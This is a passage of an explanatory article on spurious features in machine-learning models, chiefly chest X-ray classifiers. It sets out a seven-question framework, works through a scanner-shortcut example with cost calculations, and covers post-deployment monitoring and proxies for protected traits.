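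A simpler check, training a classifier to read the attribute from the network's internal features, can be misleading. In Achara and colleagues' chest X-ray test, such a classifier recognized sex with an AUC of 0.92 in the network that relied on sex and 0.91 in the balanced one. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) found that three of the detectors they tested always reported a shortcut in artificial data that contained none. Requiring at least seven of twelve detectors to agree eliminated these false alarms but would have missed a weak shortcut that only five found.

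What looks like reliance on a spurious feature may also reflect real differences between cases. Many diseases are more common in older patients, so a good model might use signs of age. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained many versions of a model whose internal features carried more or less information about age, and checked whether performance gaps between age groups changed with the amount of that information. When they exaggerated the age difference between patients with and without fluid around the lungs, the versions with less age information were clearly fairer. A model for skin conditions was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, but the amount of age information had no significant effect on this gap, so removing it would probably not have helped. Because the test measures fairness, it could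 miss a shortcut that harms every age group equally.

Once a developer has established that a model relies on a spurious feature, it helps to know whether that feature alone can determine the model's answer. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) calls a spurious feature harmful only if it can. For example, several image classifiers labelled pictures of a bird feeder with no bird as "hummingbird". But a feature that only changes the probability of an answer can still cause errors in doubtful cases.

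### Seven questions, in order

The questions below combine results from causal inference, ecology and machine learning. They are a synthesis, not an established standard.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | What to do without that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In which settings will people use the model? | A list of sites, dates, types of case and decisions | Allow only the settings in which somebody has tested it |
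| 2. Is the mechanism behind the link the same in all of them? | The path test, with a stated reason for every selection node left out | Assume the mechanism can change, and go on to question 4 |
| 3. Do the inputs, taken together, stay within the training conditions? | Novelty measures that include the variables the feature stands in for | Collect labelled cases from the new setting first |
| 4. Does the worst plausible change leave the link above the break-even point, given the costs of errors? | Past records, or a bound derived from the diagram | Assume the link can reverse |
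| 5. Can anyone alter the feature, and would they gain from it? | The cost of altering it compared with the benefit | Assume that people will learn what the model rewards |
| 6. Would somebody notice a failure in time? | The number of labelled cases per week, the delay and the harm meanwhile | Require a wider margin in question 4 |
| 7. Would removing or correcting the feature do better? | A test of each alternative in the same settings, including the worst group | Build an alternative to fall back on |

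The list of settings comes first because every later answer depends on it. A "no" to question 4 rules the feature out unless a correction solves the problem, but a "no" to question 2 doesn't. A model that passes the first six questions may still be the wrong choice if a better version is available, and every version has to stay under the risk limit.

### A scanner shortcut in the training hospitals

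Zech and colleagues found a difference between scanners at Mount Sinai that a network could use as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. The wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of the ward X-rays and 32.8% of the emergency ones. A network could identify the department from the image every time. The researchers noticed the difference between the scanners only when they looked through images by hand.

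Suppose two hospitals have the same arrangement but a wider gap, with pneumonia in 40% of ward patients and 10% of emergency patients. A marked opacity appears in 60% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of the others, and a faint one in 30% and 20%. The hospitals consider a missed case as bad as three false alarms, so the model should flag an X-ray for review when the probability of pneumonia is above 25%. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities are:

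| Opacity | Ward scanner | Emergency scanner | Scanner ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 89% | 57% | 80% |
| Faint | 50% | 14% | 33% |
| None | 8% | 1% | 4% |

A model that uses the scanner and one that ignores it differ in only one decision. The model that ignores the scanner flags an emergency X-ray with a faint opacity, and the model that uses it does not. At Mount Sinai's actual rates, using the scanner would not change any decision, because a faint opacity would mean a probability above 25% on both machines.

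The developers can detect this reliance by comparing how often the model flags patients without pneumonia on each scanner. It flags 25% of those scanned on the ward scanner and 5% of those scanned on the emergency scanner. The difference could arise because ward patients have more opacities from other illnesses, so the developers also process emergency images to look as if they came from the ward scanner. If the model then flags the faint opacities, it is relying on the scanner.

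The hospitals plan to use the model until they replace their scanners in two years (question 1). Their equipment records assign each scanner to one department, but the pneumonia rate varies with the season, so the relation fails the path test (question 2). The scanners, departments and types of patient are the same as in the training data (question 3).

For question 4, the model with the scanner does better as long as fewer than 25% of emergency patients with a faint opacity have pneumonia. A faint opacity multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 1.5, and a probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. If $p$ is the pneumonia rate among emergency patients, the break-even point is therefore where

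$$1.5 \times \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{2}{11} \approx 18.2\%$$

The highest monthly rate in the hospitals' records is 15%, which leaves a small margin. Nobody gains by moving a patient to the other scanner (question 5), and the hospitals can check a sample of diagnoses every week (question 6). The table below gives the results for 2,000 patients, half on each scanner, with the downside measured in false alarms.

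| | Missed cases | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals, using the scanner | 80 | 195 | 435 |
| Training hospitals, ignoring the scanner | 50 | 375 | 525 |
| New hospital, using the scanner | 170 | 255 | 765 |
| New hospital, ignoring the scanner | 50 | 375 | 525 |

In the training hospitals, removing the scanner's influence would make the model's decisions worse. A model that took the department as an input instead would make the same decisions as the current model and would keep working if somebody moved a scanner. The hospitals can keep the shortcut for now, but the developers should have the replacement model ready before the scanners are due for replacement (question 7).

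This decision depends on how the hospitals define acceptable risk. The model misses 16% of all pneumonia cases, but 40% of those in the emergency department. A hospital that allowed no department to miss more than 25% would have to reject the model despite its lower average cost.

The decision also depends on who acts on the model's output. Badgeley and colleagues point out that a fully automatic system can benefit from hospital variables even if nobody knows it uses them, while a doctor who already knows the patient's circumstances may count the same evidence twice. If the model gives an emergency patient a low probability partly because of the scanner, the doctor shouldn't lower it again because the patient came from the emergency department.

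### The same model in a new hospital

A third hospital has scanners from the same two manufacturers but swaps their uses, so its wards have the type of scanner that the training hospitals use for emergencies. The pneumonia rates in its departments are the same as before.

The answer to question 2 is now clearly no, because each hospital's purchasing decisions determine which scanner goes where. The answer to question 3 is also no, because both scanners and both departments appear in the training data, but no training patient had this combination of scanner and department. A novelty measure that included the department would flag every patient, while one that used only the images might flag very few.

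The shortcut also fails question 4. Of the patients imaged on the scanner that the model associates with emergencies, 40% now have pneumonia, far above the break-even rate of 18.2%. The model misses 170 cases per 2,000 patients, more than three times as many as the version that ignores the scanner. The new hospital should not use the shortcut.

If the developers didn't know how the new hospital used its scanners, they could weigh the two possibilities. Keeping the shortcut is better by 90 if the arrangement is the familiar one and worse by 240 if it is reversed, so keeping it is better on average only if the probability of a reversal is below 90/330, or 27%. They could also ask the hospital or diagnose a few patients. Four or more cases among 13 patients would occur only 3% of the time at a pneumonia rate of 10%, compared with 83% of the time at a rate of 40%.

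The new hospital then needs a version that ignores the scanner. The developers can build it by choosing training data in which pneumonia is equally common on both machines, or by making the images look more alike. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) presents a correction for differences in how scanners respond to exposure, and reports better results on three scanners that were absent from the training data for the task. The developers should repeat the reliance tests on the new version, because other marks in the image may still identify the scanner.

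Once the new hospital has enough labelled cases, the developers can add its departments and their pneumonia rates, which would lower the cost from 525 to 435. Local data often help. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), a study of chest X-rays in Thailand, cites earlier work by the same team in which local adaptation closed much of the performance gap. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) recommends further checks in live use, including whether a fixed decision threshold still works, whether the probabilities are accurate locally and how the model performs in each subgroup.

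### Monitoring and fallback

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They propose deciding in advance how large a drop in performance is acceptable, then testing statistically whether the actual drop exceeds that limit. They also warn that average performance can hide a decline in one group of patients.

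For a spurious feature, the threshold is the break-even point. The training hospitals should track what share of emergency patients with a faint opacity have pneumonia, because the scanner changes the decision only for these patients. The share is now 14%, and the break-even point is 25%. The model doesn't flag these patients, so ordinary follow-up may never reveal which of them have pneumonia. The hospitals therefore have to confirm the diagnoses of a random sample.

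Let $p_0$ be the present share and $p_1$ the share at the break-even point. The approximate number of labelled patients required is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

The constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a rise to $p_1$. For a rise from 14.3% to 25%, the hospitals need 77 patients. If they confirm 20 diagnoses a week, that takes about four weeks, plus the delay before each diagnosis is certain.

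In the worst winter month, when 15% of emergency patients have pneumonia, the share is already 21%. Detecting a rise to 25% would take about 645 patients, or 32 weeks at the same pace, and winter would be over by then. So monitoring gives little protection when the normal level is close to the break-even point. The hospitals could instead switch to the other version whenever the emergency pneumonia rate reached 15%, without waiting for proof that the shortcut had failed.

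The formula assumes a single test, so hospitals that repeat the test every week will have more false alarms. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period of use, however often anyone checks. It raises an alarm when a cautious low estimate of the model's average loss since deployment exceeds a cautious high estimate of its original loss by more than a chosen tolerance.

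To reduce the number of true labels needed, a second model labels many other cases. The monitor calculates the loss against these artificial labels and uses the few cases with true labels to correct the resulting bias. The correction works on average even if the second model is inaccurate, but an inaccurate model saves few true labels.

Averaging over the whole period can delay the alarm. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% for 40 weeks and 20% afterwards. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the running average takes another 40 weeks to reach the limit, even with unlimited data. A hospital that fears sudden changes should therefore also track a shorter period, such as the last month.

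Hospitals can detect some changes without labels. If somebody swapped the scanners in the training hospitals, the model would miss 120 more cases per 2,000 patients than the version that ignores the scanner, or 24 more a week at 400 patients a week. X-ray files normally record the machine, so the hospitals can check every day that each scanner is still in its usual department.

General alarms for changes in the data are harder to interpret. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal features of two chest X-ray networks without changing any output. A monitor of the internal features raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. When they altered the images instead, for example by blurring them, the internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. They suggest that an alarm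 about internal features may justify checking the equipment and image processing, while an alarm designed to detect harm calls for human review, recalibration or a return to an earlier model. Stable outputs don't prove safety either, because the share of patients with pneumonia can rise while the outputs stay the same.

The hospitals need to have the version that ignores the scanner ready before the monitor raises an alarm. They can run it in the background and record where it disagrees with the current version, which also identifies the patients whose diagnoses they need to confirm. They should also plan for the extra work, because this version flags 825 of every 2,000 X-rays instead of 615. Switching unnecessarily does as much harm as 90 false alarms per 2,000 patients, while failing to switch after a scanner swap does as much harm as 240. The hospitals may therefore prefer a more sensitive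 monitor, even if it raises a false alarm more than 5% of the time.

### Reliable proxies for protected traits

A feature can pass all seven questions and still be unacceptable. Suppose an applicant's postcode predicts loan defaults equally well year after year. If ethnic groups tend to live in different areas, a lender that uses the postcode may reject more applicants from one group, even if the model never receives ethnicity data. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a rule that applies to everyone can be unlawful if it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the organization can show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Accuracy may help to justify the rule, but it does not guarantee that the rule is lawful. The law differs between countries and uses, so developers should get legal advice before starting on the seven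 questions.

Using a trait can also be unfair without making the model more accurate. Brown and colleagues studied a network that detected enlarged hearts on X-rays, and found that its fairness between Black and White patients depended on how much information about race was in its features. Some versions were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

In medicine, ignoring a trait can also do harm. Breast cancer is far more common in women, and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so a model that doesn't know a patient's sex or skin tone may make worse predictions. But a model that relies too heavily on these traits is likely to miss breast cancer in men and melanoma on dark skin, and these errors would barely lower its average accuracy because such cases are rare.
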